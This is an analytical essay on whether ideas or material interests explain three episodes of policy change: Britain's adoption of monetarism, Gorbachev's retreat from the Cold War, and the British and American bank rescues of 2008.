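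Several alternatives were available by then. One, from a group of Cambridge economists, lost credibility in 1975–76 when some of its core predictions failed. Monetarism was better developed and had strong support among American economists, but few British ones accepted it, and government economists were almost as Keynesian in 1979 as in 1970. Thatcher and a few Conservative colleagues adopted monetarism. Hall thinks they were sincerely looking for a cure, but that it appealed to them largely because it gave new reasons for what the right of the party already wanted, a smaller state and weaker unions. Once in office, Thatcher appointed monetarists to key posts, and by 1982 the Treasury and the Bank of England worked in monetarist terms.

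The political scientist Hugh Heclo wrote that governments both "power" and "puzzle", meaning that they struggle for power and also try to work out what to do. Hall finds plenty of both in Britain's turn to monetarism. He also thinks the collapse of incomes policy in the winter of 1979 probably did more to elect Thatcher than any enthusiasm for monetarism.

Historians have also described how these ideas spread. *Intellectual Histories of Neoliberalism and their Limits* (Jackson, 2026) recounts that Hayek founded the Mont Pèlerin Society in 1947 to revive market liberalism, and argued two years later that journalists, novelists and other "second-hand dealers in ideas" set the limits of what people consider feasible. His allies therefore built think tanks, funded by sympathetic businessmen, to supply these intermediaries with arguments. In Britain the main ones were the Institute of Economic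 Affairs (IEA) and later the Centre for Policy Studies.

Keith Joseph, a senior Conservative, gave a series of speeches in 1974 that blamed Britain's troubles on loose money and too much government. That summer he wrote to Ralph Harris of the IEA that he was "steeping myself in Hayek" and was ashamed not to have read him earlier. The letter favours the constructivists on the private-record test, since Joseph was evidently taking in the ideas he was preaching. However, Harris published the pamphlets Joseph had taken on holiday, so Joseph was unlikely to confess other motives to him.

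### Chibber's argument that power came first

The sociologist Vivek Chibber thinks the debate between economists was largely irrelevant to the turn to free-market policy. In *Power, Not Economic Theory, Created Neoliberalism*, the transcript of a November 2025 episode of the podcast Confronting Capitalism, he claims the turn would have happened even if Friedman and Hayek had never existed.

Chibber notes that free-market doctrine was the orthodoxy of the 1920s, and that Keynes had to argue against Arthur Pigou, who taught it at Cambridge. The doctrine never disappeared. In the 1950s and 1960s Friedman held a chair at Chicago, and economists at Harvard and MIT leaned the same way. Politicians ignored these ideas even though they had support at leading universities. Chibber finds that today social democratic economists are in the same position, having criticised neoliberalism from Harvard,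 Yale and MIT for thirty years without getting a hearing.

Chibber argues that politicians first commit to a course for political reasons, then look for economists who can justify it and help them work out the details. He illustrates this with a letter he found in an Indian archive while researching a book on planning. It gave India's planners three pages of advice on running price controls and managing demand. He took it for the work of a committed Keynesian until he saw that the author was Friedman. Chibber thinks Friedman knew the planners would not listen to anyone who opposed planning. One letter recalled in conversation is weak evidence, but it suggests that politicians' priorities might shape the advice experts offer as well as which experts politicians consult.

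Chibber argues that class power sets policy priorities. Employers tolerated the welfare state while unions were strong enough to make fighting it too disruptive. When profits fell in the 1970s, firms found it harder to absorb costs such as corporate taxes, pensions and safety rules. American businesses decided they had to cut back the welfare state and weaken the unions that would defend it. Politicians responded to business, their most important constituency, and Friedman got his audience only after that.

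Chibber argues that someone who believes ideas caused the turn will spend money on newspaper articles and try to get the right economist into the White House. He would spend it on organising workers and neighbourhoods, because "if you get the power, the ideas will come."

The argument from dates is strong, and people who think good ideas win by their quality have no answer to it. But it doesn't show that the ideas were irrelevant, because ideas that have had no effect for years can still matter when circumstances change. Chibber partly accepts this. He says that ideas can be influential when powerful organisations take them up and see their own interests expressed in them. This is close to Blyth's view, except that Chibber takes the interests as given.

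His account of what changed also fits Britain imperfectly. If a shift in class power produced the policy, labour should have weakened first, but British union membership peaked in 1979, the year Thatcher took office, and fell under her government.

The growing power of finance is a better candidate for a materialist explanation. Jackson cites the historian Aled Davies, who found that the growth of large institutional investors, freer banking and unregulated capital markets in London undermined the post-war economic model in the 1960s and 1970s. Hall also describes the Labour government of 1974–79 as held hostage by buyers of government debt, who demanded spending cuts or higher interest rates. This shift in power came before the change in policy and didn't depend on defeating the unions.

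### Policy that did not follow the blueprint

Damien Cahill, a political economist at the University of Sydney, makes a different objection in *More and Lots of It* (2014). He points out that public spending grew as a share of national income from the 1970s, and regulation also expanded, partly because privatised industries needed new agencies to oversee them. The state should have shrunk if governments had been carrying out the ideas of Hayek and Friedman, so he concludes that free-market doctrines were "discursive weapons", which politicians used selectively to justify policies that had other causes.

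Cahill also notes that neoliberalism survived the crash of 2008, although many critics had expected it to collapse because the crisis had discredited the theory. Joseph Stiglitz hoped for this in July 2008, and the Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd wrote a 5,000-word essay on the subject. But in April 2014 the president of the European Central Bank, Mario Draghi, was still urging governments to loosen labour markets and adopt "growth friendly taxation". Cahill argues that the policies lasted for reasons other than belief in the theory. Treaties and competition rules committed states to them, many firms had come to depend on flexible labour, and unions were too weak to resist. In *Why I Wrote 'The End of Laissez-Faire?'*, Cahill (2015) says he reached this view partly by studying Australian think tanks, and he calls the story that intellectuals caused the policy revolution problematic at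 best and a fairy tale at worst.

His point about spending is weaker than it looks, because a government can intend to shrink the state and fail when unemployment raises the cost of benefits or voters oppose hospital cuts. Friedman complained in 1982 that the country had moved further from his principles on many of his proposals.

The failed prediction is more damaging to the constructivists, and Schmidt and Mark Thatcher wrote their essay to address it. They give five reasons why neoliberal ideas have lasted in Europe. The ideas are general and flexible enough to suit many parties. Governments never applied them in full, so believers can blame the failures on compromise. The ideas also did better in debate than their rivals. The last two reasons, that powerful people gain from the ideas and that institutions are built around them, are ones a materialist could also give.

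Schmidt and Thatcher attribute neoliberal ideas to both Silvio Berlusconi and Tony Blair, and find them in calls for the state to retreat and in calls for a strong state. Ideas flexible enough to fit so many policies can't explain much about why a government chose a particular policy.

The sociologist Aaron Major made the political case against ideas-based accounts in "Ideas Without Power", a 2018 essay in *Catalyst*. He admires the historical detail in these works but thinks it undercuts their thesis, because it shows politicians and institutions manoeuvring for advantage, and experts look influential only if the reader ignores this manoeuvring. He also thinks the thesis weakens the left, because if bankers caused the 2008 crash by trusting bad economics, the remedy is for banks to hire different economists. Major contrasts this with Keynes's proposal for an international clearing union,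 which would have taken away financiers' power to force austerity on governments by withholding credit.

If an account discourages organising, that is no evidence that it is false. Major's complaint about the narratives is more serious, and it applies to Hall, whose story depends on an election, a party faction and the bond market.

Morton's *The Who of Power?* (2015) presents Cahill's book as a challenge to constructivists as well as to free-market believers, and calls for more attention to who holds power. In a 2008 article on "the deficits of discourse", Morton and Andreas Bieler asked constructivists why one set of ideas beats another. Hall's answer for Britain is that monetarism was more coherent than its rivals and suited the Conservative Party. But the second reason depends on what Conservatives already wanted.

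### Did business know what it wanted?

Constructivists reply that the critics take the interests of business for granted. Chibber says that American businesses "came to the conclusion" that they could escape stagnation only by cutting the welfare state and weakening the unions. That is a diagnosis, and firms with shrinking profits could have reached a different one and asked for subsidies, protection from imports, wage controls or more government spending to raise demand.

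Hall has evidence that British producers did want something else. Edward Heath's Conservative government, elected in 1970, and Thatcher's both took office promising lower inflation, lower taxes and a smaller state. Both then faced recession, rising unemployment and intense pressure from producer groups to stimulate the economy. Heath gave in and reversed his policy, but Thatcher did not. Hall thinks this was because Heath had only a list of promises with no economic theory behind it, so when the recession came he could only turn to Keynesian advice to spend, while monetarism gave Thatcher reasons to refuse.

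This is the most awkward fact for Chibber, because a government that acts for business should give way when organised business objects. He could reply that manufacturers wanted relief that year while investors as a whole gained from lower inflation and weaker unions, and he may be right. But then business had no single interest, and somebody had to decide whose view of what was good for business counted. The comparison is also imperfect, because Thatcher had watched Heath's reversal fail, as Hall notes, and the unions had become much less popular by then. With only two governments to compare, we can't tell how much of the difference was due to monetarism.

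Even so, the reply is more convincing for some policies than for others. Employers know without an economist's help that they want to pay lower wages and dismiss people more easily, but they need one to tell them that the government should publish a target for money supply growth.

The timing of those targets is also evidence against a simple account in which business put its party into power and got its policy. A Labour government adopted them in 1976, three years before Thatcher won. That year the prime minister, James Callaghan, told his party's conference that they used to think a country could spend its way out of recession, but "that option no longer exists". In the United States, the Federal Reserve turned to controlling money growth in October 1979, more than a year before Reagan took office, under a chairman whom the Democratic president Jimmy Carter had appointed.

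Hall explains Labour's conduct more by market pressure than by persuasion. Financial markets forced many of the changes on a government that had to keep selling its debt, which is an instance of structural power. But he adds that monetarism was popular in those markets, and that this influenced both the Bank of England and the government. Investors had leverage because of their wealth, but what they demanded depended partly on their theory of inflation. An investor who thinks that too much money causes inflation will sell government bonds when the money supply figures are high, while one who blames wage settlements will watch the unions instead.

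Labour's targets were only part of the turn, however. Hall treats them as improvised changes by a government that was losing control, and he dates the sharpest break to the years after 1979, when reducing inflation replaced reducing unemployment as the main goal. The election and the groups that won it therefore mattered.

Comparing countries should help here, because inflation and slow growth troubled most rich countries in the 1970s, and Schmidt and Thatcher describe quite different responses. Scandinavian Social Democrats added market elements to "save the welfare state". Germany had its own tradition, ordoliberalism, which gives the state a more active part in the market and larger social obligations. National ideas might explain the difference if business wanted much the same everywhere, but unions were far stronger in Scandinavia than in the United States, so a materialist would also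 expect milder free-market policies there. Chibber adds that the Nordic countries built the most ambitious welfare states while making little use of Keynes, which suggests that labour could get its policies without the doctrine usually credited with them. Schmidt and Thatcher don't try to explain why policies differed, and a fair test would need countries with a similar balance of power between business and labour.

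Carstensen's *Of Paradigms and Power* describes how successive British prime ministers after Thatcher reinterpreted the paradigm they had inherited. Blair and his chancellor, Gordon Brown, wanted a growing state to improve health and education, while David Cameron and George Osborne set out to shrink it. A paradigm that allowed both can't have dictated the size of the state. In *Learning and change in 20th-century British economic policy*, Pemberton and Oliver also amend Hall, arguing that a paradigm can fail without a wholesale replacement and that the battle among officials may matter as much as the one between parties.

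### Which reforms, and for whom

The timing test shows that free-market ideas were not sufficient to change policy. Goldwater already held them in 1964. In Britain, Enoch Powell, a Conservative politician and member of the Mont Pèlerin Society, argued for them vigorously in public in the late 1960s, but with much less success than Joseph and Thatcher had a few years later. Jackson thinks Powell failed partly because he spoke as an outsider and partly because the economy did not yet look bad enough for voters to believe in a general crisis.

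As usual with a large shock, we can't tell from the test which later change made the difference. Between Powell's speeches and Thatcher's election, inflation rose sharply, profits fell, investors gained power over the government and officials lost faith in their forecasts. Blyth would point to the officials' uncertainty and Chibber to the fall in profits.

It is harder to say whether the ideas were necessary. Jackson argues that something like monetarism was, because a government can only adopt an economic policy that investors, officials and commentators find technically credible. Monetarism was credible in the 1970s because economists had spent years developing it. In his 1967 address to the American Economic Association, Friedman persuaded many people that higher inflation could not lower unemployment for long, since workers learn to expect the price rises and demand wages to match. A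 contributor to the blog Progress in Political Economy makes the simpler argument that no politician could hope to win an election by openly promising to raise inequality at the expense of most voters.

A materialist can accept that some respectable theory was necessary but deny that it had to be monetarism. Schmidt and Thatcher see monetarism as a new version of the "sound money" doctrine of the 1920s. Later events also suggest that it was dispensable. By 1985 Margaret Thatcher's government had all but given up strict money targets, after officials persuaded the chancellor that the targets did not work, but it did not return to Keynesian policy. Hall counts this as a change of instrument within the new paradigm. That may be right, but the government kept its aims after losing much of the theory that had justified them.

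The ideas more plausibly shaped particular reforms. The Thatcher government gave small investors priority when it sold state companies, and it sold council houses to their tenants at large discounts. The Treasury often objected to the lost revenue. Jackson draws on the historian Matthew Francis, who traces these choices to a long argument among Conservatives about property ownership as a form of democracy. A government that wanted only revenue would have sold to the highest bidder, but one that wanted grateful voters might have made the same choices as Thatcher's.

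Jackson's example of council services is easier to trace. In 1980 the Adam Smith Institute, a think tank, published a pamphlet by a councillor, Michael Forsyth, proposing that councils put their services out to competitive tender. Thatcher's policy unit ordered 20,000 copies for Conservative councils, and the government extended compulsory tendering over the following years. The think tanks got only part of what they wanted on pensions. The Centre for Policy Studies pressed for individual funds that workers would own and manage, but ministers settled for a choice between providers after meeting practical difficulties and opposition within government. In 1995 John Major's government introduced vouchers for nursery education, which the Adam Smith Institute had recommended in a pamphlet by David Soskin. Soskin owned a chain of private nurseries and soon went to work in Major's policy unit, so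 it is hard to tell whether the policy came from the strength of the idea or from his business interests.

Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* lists fourteen U.S. government activities that he thought unjustified, including price supports and tariffs. By his count, the government had ended only one of them, the peacetime draft, by 1982, when Reagan was president. Friedman recalled a debate at the University of Wisconsin in the late 1960s in which his opponent read the list aloud to make him look reactionary. The students enjoyed it until the opponent reached conscription, and then they applauded Friedman.

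## The Soviet retreat from the Cold War, 1985–91

Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Union in March 1985, and within six years his government had given up most of the positions it had held against the United States. In December 1987 the two countries signed a treaty scrapping their medium-range land-based missiles. A year later Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million men without asking for anything in return. In 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall, and in 1990 he accepted that a united Germany would belong to NATO, the Western military alliance. The Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, but why it did so is a separate question from why it changed its foreign policy.

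The Soviet retreat involved cooperation between armed rivals, as would any AI agreement between the United States and China. It also did much to make constructivism respectable in the study of international relations. Alexander Wendt, a leading constructivist, wrote that the usual theories, which start from material power and interests, had difficulty explaining the end of the Cold War, and that this sped up constructivism's revival.

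### New thinking

Gorbachev called his foreign policy "new thinking". The reference series Country Studies describes it as an attempt to solve global problems through shared moral principles, in place of the Marxist-Leninist belief in an irreconcilable conflict between capitalism and communism. Smolansky, in *Soviet Foreign Policy under Gorbachev*, picks out the concepts of "global interdependence", which meant that science and technology had tied all countries together, especially their economies, and "mutuality of security", which meant roughly that neither superpower could be safe while the other felt threatened. A leader who believes in mutual security has a reason to give up weapons that alarm his rival even if he gets nothing in return, whereas one who sees security as a contest would want something in exchange.

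These ideas were older than Gorbachev's government. Robert English's *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2000) is a history of the Soviet intellectuals who developed them. A 2001 review in the Catholic magazine *America*, "Rethinking New Thinking", credits English with refuting the belief that Soviet society stopped questioning itself when the political thaw ended in the mid-1960s. Many of these intellectuals worked in Moscow research institutes that advised the government, and some knew their Western counterparts well. Soviet and Western scientists had met at the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons since 1957. Georgy Arbatov, who ran the institute that studied the United States, also sat on the Palme Commission, an international group that argued for "common security" in 1982. Scholars including Matthew Evangelista and Thomas Risse-Kappen think such contacts brought ideas about arms control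 into Soviet policy.

The argument resembles Blyth's in that specialists supply the new idea to a leader whose old policy is failing. In the more cautious version, Soviet leaders had always wanted to make their country safe, and new thinking gave them a better understanding of how to do it. Constructivists go further and argue that the Soviet elite came to see itself differently, so that its basic interest changed from opposing the liberal West to joining it. Both versions depend on the leaders still having had a real choice despite economic trouble. Scholars in the 1990s often said that a declining Soviet Union could as easily have become more aggressive or muddled through.

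In *Perestroika and New Thinking*, Gorbachev recalls that people everywhere he went asked him to do whatever was needed to prevent war, and says it was clear to him that the arms race would not bring lasting peace. This is a politician explaining his own motives after the event. Snyder (1988), writing at the time, was less flattering. He thought that Gorbachev's economic programme required cheaper military and Third World policies and stable relations with the West, and that Gorbachev and his allies promoted strategic concepts that suited the programme. Snyder's account applies the materialist's selection argument to a single leader.

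### The economic argument

Brooks and Wohlforth complained in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that scholars had produced dozens of models of how ideas changed Soviet policy but few studies of how much the economy constrained it. They set out to measure that constraint.

Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960 and got much worse from the mid-1970s. Even on the CIA's estimates, which probably overstate Soviet growth, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster in the decade before 1985. Britain's annual growth trailed Germany's by only 0.8 points between 1893 and 1913, and Britain responded by changing its foreign policy. Britain could also hope that its rivals would check one another, whereas the Soviet Union's one main rival was allied with most of the other advanced economies. At its relative peak in 1970, the Soviet economy was 57 per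 cent as large as the American one, and many economists consider even that figure too high.

In the early 1980s the military took about 40 per cent of the Soviet budget and 15 to 20 per cent of national output, at least four times the American share. Subsidies to Eastern Europe were rising while growth there fell from 3.2 per cent a year in the 1970s to 0.9 per cent in 1981–85. According to Gorbachev, 20 billion of the 25 billion roubles spent on science went to military research. The country was nevertheless falling behind in electronics, on which the next generation of weapons would depend. In 1987 it produced 51,000 personal computers, compared with 8.7 million in the United States.

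Brooks and Wohlforth's most original argument is that the Soviet bloc was cut off from a change in how Western companies organised production. As technology became more expensive to develop, firms in different countries began to share the cost. One study of information technology and biotechnology counted an average of 6.5 new agreements a year between firms in 1970–75 and 271 a year in 1984–87. More than 90 per cent of such alliances in the 1980s were within Western Europe, Japan and North America. Soviet factories had to make nearly everything within their own bloc. The industries that were internationalising fastest, such as computers and aerospace, also supplied modern armies.

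The Soviet Union had a material reason to move closer to the West, which matters for the constructivist claim about identity. When Russian governments fell behind technologically, they had traditionally cut consumption and put more resources into catching up. By the 1980s this was becoming unaffordable. The alternative was to bring in foreign firms, but Western governments restricted technology trade with the Soviet Union and would not relax the restrictions until its foreign policy became milder. In 1987 the Soviet government legalised foreign direct investment for the first time since the 1920s.

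At first, Gorbachev planned higher military spending for 1986–90, tried to win the war in Afghanistan by escalating it, and agreed to send more arms to allies in the Third World. He expected a programme called "acceleration" to revive the economy and pay for all this. Figures collected by Brooks and Wohlforth show that the programme failed.

| | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
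| Growth of output (% a year) | 4.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | −12 |
| Budget deficit (% of GDP) | 2.4 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 11 | 14 |
| Internal debt (% of GDP) | 20 | 22 | 36 | 43 | 55 |

They date the radical phase of Gorbachev's foreign policy to 1988, when it was clear that acceleration had failed, and say he started to rely on the more radical new thinkers only then. They conclude that the ideas were largely "endogenous", meaning that they affected policy mainly because material conditions had changed.

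### Did Gorbachev's critics have an alternative?

If new thinking decided how Soviet leaders judged the economy, officials who rejected it should have judged the economy differently. Brooks and Wohlforth therefore looked at the hard-liners and found that many agreed with Gorbachev about the problem. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, joined the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991. Asked in 1999 whether the Soviet Union had needed to get out of the Cold War, he answered "absolutely", because it lacked the power to oppose the whole of NATO. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the general staff, hanged himself when the coup collapsed. He had written with a fellow traditionalist that the economic possibilities for confrontation "had been exhausted". Oleg Baklanov, who oversaw the defence industry for the Communist Party, disputed the figures. He told Gorbachev that the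 military took less than 12 per cent of output, while Gorbachev put it at 20 per cent. Few people believed Baklanov, and he later conceded that it might have been 15 per cent.

Observers at the time had expected much more resistance. A declassified assessment published by the National Security Archive, written before Gorbachev met Ronald Reagan in Geneva in November 1985, warned that even suggesting a shift of resources out of defence might split the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Simes, in *Gorbachev*, thought that no economic benefit would reconcile the Soviet elite to losing its dream of imperial greatness, although he didn't expect the Politburo to stop Gorbachev from scaling down Soviet ambitions abroad.

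Robert English answered in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002). Brooks and Wohlforth's rejoinder in the same journal, *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research* (2002), quotes him at length. English accepted that the Soviet Union was badly overextended and that economic necessity was Gorbachev's best argument against his opponents. He called decline necessary for the reforms but not sufficient. Most of the leadership, he wrote, had been "largely content to muddle through indefinitely", so a different general secretary might well have let the country decline slowly. He also pointed to officials who delayed arms control and obstructed better relations with the West. He argued that they eventually gave way partly because Gorbachev was a skilful tactician and partly because they wanted to keep their jobs, as Yazov did.

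He cited an alternative policy described by General Makhmut Gareev, a former deputy chief of the general staff, who said that he and his superior had wanted to leave Third World dependencies, stay out of Afghanistan and stop matching the Americans weapon for weapon. Brooks and Wohlforth went back to the interview and found that Gareev had also wanted a smaller army, fewer troops in Eastern Europe and no more aircraft carriers, so his alternative was also a policy of retrenchment. He had wanted a crash programme in military electronics as well, which would have been hard to pay for when the military already took 80 per cent of the science budget.

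The rest of the rejoinder is about how to weigh evidence from a single case. Brooks and Wohlforth say they never claimed that decline made retreat certain, only that it made retreat the most likely response. They think that "necessary" and "sufficient" are the wrong terms for such a claim, since everyone agrees that material pressure and ideas were both necessary and that neither was enough. They then give four rules for judging whether opponents had a real alternative:

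- Any large change of policy provokes resistance, so the analyst should ask whether there was less of it than one would expect.
- People out of power can ask for incompatible things. Yegor Ligachev, the leading conservative in the Politburo, wanted to cut military spending and keep the country's military standing.
- Leaders appoint people who agree with them, so the analyst should look at what an official thought before his promotion and how he later argued with colleagues.
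- If hard-liners had a motive to hide their old opposition, then so did Baklanov, who was quite open about his.

They apply the third rule to Yazov, using the biography English had relied on. Yazov had worried about the cost of the arms race before his promotion. As minister he commissioned a study of Russian military reforms since the sixteenth century, and was most impressed by the troop cuts that followed the Crimean War. He then defended Gorbachev's reductions to other officers mainly on economic grounds. This is good evidence that he meant what he said in 1999.

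Brooks and Wohlforth make the stronger argument about Gareev and Yazov, but their test is too easy for the materialist side to pass. They look for a coherent rival strategy and find none, but a country can decline slowly without a strategy. Leonid Brezhnev's government drifted for years without one, and a declassified CIA paper on Gorbachev's Soviet Union listed "remarkable political stability" among the country's strengths. Brooks and Wohlforth also ask English how probable the alternatives were, but their own estimate is no more precise than "most likely".

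Brooks and Wohlforth's table also shows the deficit nearly quadrupling between 1986 and 1988, which they attribute to Gorbachev's own acceleration programme. Some of the pressure that pushed him into radical concessions therefore came from his earlier choices, and a more cautious leader might have faced less of it. This supports English's claim that the leader mattered, but it gives less support to the claim that new thinking did, because acceleration was a rather traditional Soviet plan that relied on the military industries.

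Repression was also possible, and the Chinese government chose it in June 1989. Soviet leaders were already wary of using their own troops before Gorbachev took power. In 1980–81 they ruled out invading Poland, and Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, said that the quota for interventions abroad "has been exhausted". But when the Polish government imposed martial law itself in December 1981, Moscow helped to pay for it with subsidised loans. Gorbachev did not encourage allied governments to use repression in 1989, when he had both less money to lend and different beliefs about the use of force.

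### Direction and terms

Much of the disagreement comes from treating the retreat as one decision. Brooks and Wohlforth mostly explain why the Soviet Union spent less on its rivalry with the West and sought better relations. They say that ideas may better explain "more finely grained decisions" and that their own argument can't account for every bargaining position. English mostly discusses those positions.

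Brooks and Wohlforth are convincing about the direction of Soviet policy. Brezhnev, Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, the three leaders before Gorbachev, had all tried to restrain military spending. The conservatives' and free-marketeers' economic plans both called for deeper cuts in the cost of empire than Gorbachev's did. Nuclear weapons also made retreat safer, because nobody was likely to invade a country that had thousands of them. Craig (2012), in *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse*, argues that any account of the Soviet collapse must make the nuclear revolution central. This is a material cause, although not an economic one, and Brooks and Wohlforth largely leave it aside because nuclear weapons had not changed much in the 1980s.

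Cost explains much less about the terms of the 1987 missile treaty. Scrapping missiles already built saves little money. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, including the Oka, whose range the Soviet military put below the treaty's lower limit. In 1981 the United States had proposed eliminating the longer-range missiles, and the Soviet leaders refused. By 1987 the Soviet economy was weaker, the United States had placed new missiles in Western Europe that Moscow wanted removed, and the Soviet Union had a leader who thought security was mutual. The timing test can't separate these causes. A belief in mutual security explains better than the budget does why a leader would accept unequal numbers, but Akhromeev gave an economic reason. At the Washington summit he told George Shultz, the American secretary of state, that his country had made "such a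 lopsided deal" because it was in trouble.

The treaty also came before the year when Brooks and Wohlforth say the radical concessions began. Its date fits English's account a little better, since he thinks Gorbachev had intended a radical retreat all along. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that nobody can reconstruct a leader's intentions from memoirs with that much confidence.

New thinking is most useful for explaining the troop cuts of December 1988. A government short of money has reason to shrink its army, but it would normally seek something in return, and NATO had troops it could have cut in exchange. Gorbachev cut first and hoped that the West would reciprocate. Brooks and Wohlforth call this far riskier than the earlier strategy and suggest that he hoped to weaken the alliance against him by appearing less threatening. That is plausible, but it depends on his believing that fear of the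 Soviet Union held the alliance together. A traditional Soviet strategist would have expected NATO to take the concession and ask for more. Akhromeev was troubled when the West did not quickly respond in kind.

Soviet weakness explains the terms of German unification much better than the new thinkers' ideas do. They wanted both military alliances to dissolve, leaving the Soviet Union as one of two superpowers in an undivided Europe. Instead, it lost its own alliance while the Western one took in all of Germany. Soviet output fell by 12 per cent in 1990, the country was running out of foreign currency, and West Germany was offering credits. Brooks and Wohlforth add that Gorbachev would happily have kept Eastern Europe if its citizens had not overthrown their governments, but that he was no longer willing to sacrifice much for it.

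It is harder to say whether ideas or interests kept the outcome peaceful. The Soviet Union still had more than 300,000 troops in East Germany and could have used them to delay unification or demand more in return for it. Using force would have deprived it of the credits and trade it needed, and would have contradicted what Gorbachev had been saying since 1986. Neither side in the debate says much about why unification happened so quickly. Germany was united less than a year after the Berlin Wall opened, mainly because East Germans were leaving or voting for unification and Helmut Kohl moved quickly to take advantage.

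### What Soviet leaders said in private

The Politburo's records make the private-record test unusually practical here. Mark Kramer, a historian of the Soviet bloc, found transcripts from 1980–84 full of anxious remarks about the country's relative power, made by men who were not new thinkers. On 4 October 1986, a week before he met Reagan at Reykjavik, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities". According to Brooks and Wohlforth, documents from the same session show Ligachev and Nikolai Ryzhkov, the prime minister, arguing for greater concessions on medium-range missiles. If two of the more conservative men in the room wanted to concede more, even some of the terms did not depend on new thinking, at least at that stage.

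Gorbachev talked about shared principles abroad and about exhaustion at home, but this difference doesn't prove that the principles were a cover for a material motive. If economic necessity was his best argument with conservatives in the Politburo, as English says and his critics agree, he would have used it there whatever he believed. Even Brooks and Wohlforth allow that he may have misled some hard-liners about what he wanted the savings for. He also stated his economic motive publicly, telling workers in Kiev in February 1989 that the new foreign policy would open the way to economic cooperation with the rest of the world.

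Kramer, in *Ideology and the Cold War*, doubts that the archives will ever settle the debate, even if Russia opens all of them. In a reply with the same title, Wohlforth agrees that new evidence alone never ends such a debate, but expects it to help most where the two sides make sharply different claims.

One exchange suggests how much Gorbachev withheld. After his speech to the United Nations in December 1988, the Politburo discussed whether to publish the true cost of defence, which might have quieted domestic critics of the cuts. Gorbachev refused, saying that if people knew how much the country really spent on the military, a cut of half a million men would look absurdly small.

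## Bank rescues in Britain and the United States, 2008

On 15 September 2008 the American investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. Banks in many countries had lost money on American mortgages, and nobody could tell which would fail next, so banks almost stopped lending to one another. A bank that relies on short-term loans can collapse within days if it cannot renew them. By mid-October, Britain and the United States had both decided to put public money into their large banks in exchange for shares.

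The British and American governments faced the same panic and diagnosed it in much the same way, but they got different deals. In Washington, the heads of nine large banks all accepted government money in one afternoon, although some said they didn't need it. In London, HSBC, the largest British bank, declined it. The British government ended up owning most of one weak bank and a large part of another.

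### Power without lobbying

A firm that lobbies has to hire former officials, give to campaigns and ask for meetings. Firms have structural power without doing any of this because governments leave most investment to private firms and lose office when it falls sharply, as the political scientist Charles Lindblom pointed out in the 1970s.

The American rescue began with an example. On 29 September the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion plan to help the banks by 228 votes to 205, because voters hated it. The Dow Jones share index fell 778 points that day, at the time its largest one-day points fall. Four days later the House passed a revised plan by 263 votes to 171. The banks had lobbied for the plan all along, but the fall in share prices was not a lobbying campaign, and nobody had organised it. (The Senate had also added tax breaks, so the market was not the only reason members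 changed their votes.)

Most research on structural power deals with automatic reactions of this kind. In *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, Culpepper and Reinke (2014) argue that a firm can also use its position deliberately, by refusing something the government wants. They see structural power as mutual dependence. A government needs its big banks to keep lending, and the banks need the government's permission to do business in its market. The side that could more easily do without the other has the advantage. A government can therefore have structural power over banks, and people who describe the 2008 rescue as a Wall Street triumph tend to miss this.

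### Nine banks in Washington

On 13 October the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, called the heads of nine banks to his office and asked each to sell shares to the government, for a total of $125 billion. Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo took $25 billion each, and State Street took the least, $2 billion. Paulson wanted all nine to take part because a bank that accepted help alone would have revealed its weakness, and its lenders might have pulled out.

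Richard Kovacevich, the chairman of Wells Fargo, objected that his bank was sound. Paulson told him that regulators might then find it short of capital, and that it would struggle to raise money elsewhere. Officials' talking points for the meeting, which became public the next year, were more explicit: if the offer did not appeal, "your regulator will require it in any circumstance." Publicly, the Treasury described the programme as voluntary. The private-record test is usually a way to look for bankers' influence behind a public-spirited speech, but here the hidden pressure came from the government.

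Wells Fargo did almost all its business in the United States. It could not move its branches and mortgages abroad, so it would always need the goodwill of American regulators. The other eight banks were more international, but Culpepper and Reinke find that large American banks in general could not defy regulators because their future income depended on the American market. These banks also had large lobbying budgets and many allies in Congress. If lobbying had decided the matter, Wells Fargo should have got its way.

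### HSBC and Barclays in London

The British government announced its plan on 8 October, before the Americans had settled on theirs. Like the US government, it preferred to put capital into the whole industry. HSBC publicly supported the plan but took no money, and moved £750 million of its own funds into its British subsidiary. Most of HSBC's revenue came from outside Britain, and Culpepper and Reinke argue that this allowed it to displease the Treasury. Its power came from its limited dependence on Britain rather than from a dominant role in the British economy.

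| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| First purchases | $125 billion in nine banks | £37 billion in Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), Lloyds TSB and HBOS |
| What the state bought | Non-voting preference shares | £28 billion of ordinary shares and £9 billion of preference shares |
| Annual dividend on the preference shares | 5 per cent, rising to 9 after five years | 12 per cent |
| Extra return | Warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price | Any rise in the value of the ordinary shares |
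| Large banks that refused | None | HSBC, Barclays, Standard Chartered |

Standard Chartered, which earned nearly all its income in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, fits the argument as well as HSBC does. Barclays is harder to explain because it depended much more on Britain. At the end of October it raised up to £7.3 billion, mainly from investors in Qatar and Abu Dhabi, and promised 14 per cent on part of it, more than the Treasury was charging. Its directors evidently thought it worth paying extra to avoid having the government as a shareholder. So a bank could refuse government capital if it earned most of its income abroad or if it could find another investor in time. Both cases fit Moravcsik's finding that, in European bargaining, the governments that could most easily do without a deal got the best terms.

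Health alone does not explain why HSBC refused the money. HSBC was healthier than RBS, with more deposits than loans, and perhaps did not need the money, but Wells Fargo and JPMorgan had a similar claim to be healthy and took it anyway. A healthy bank had a reason to refuse, but whether it could depended on how much it relied on its home market.

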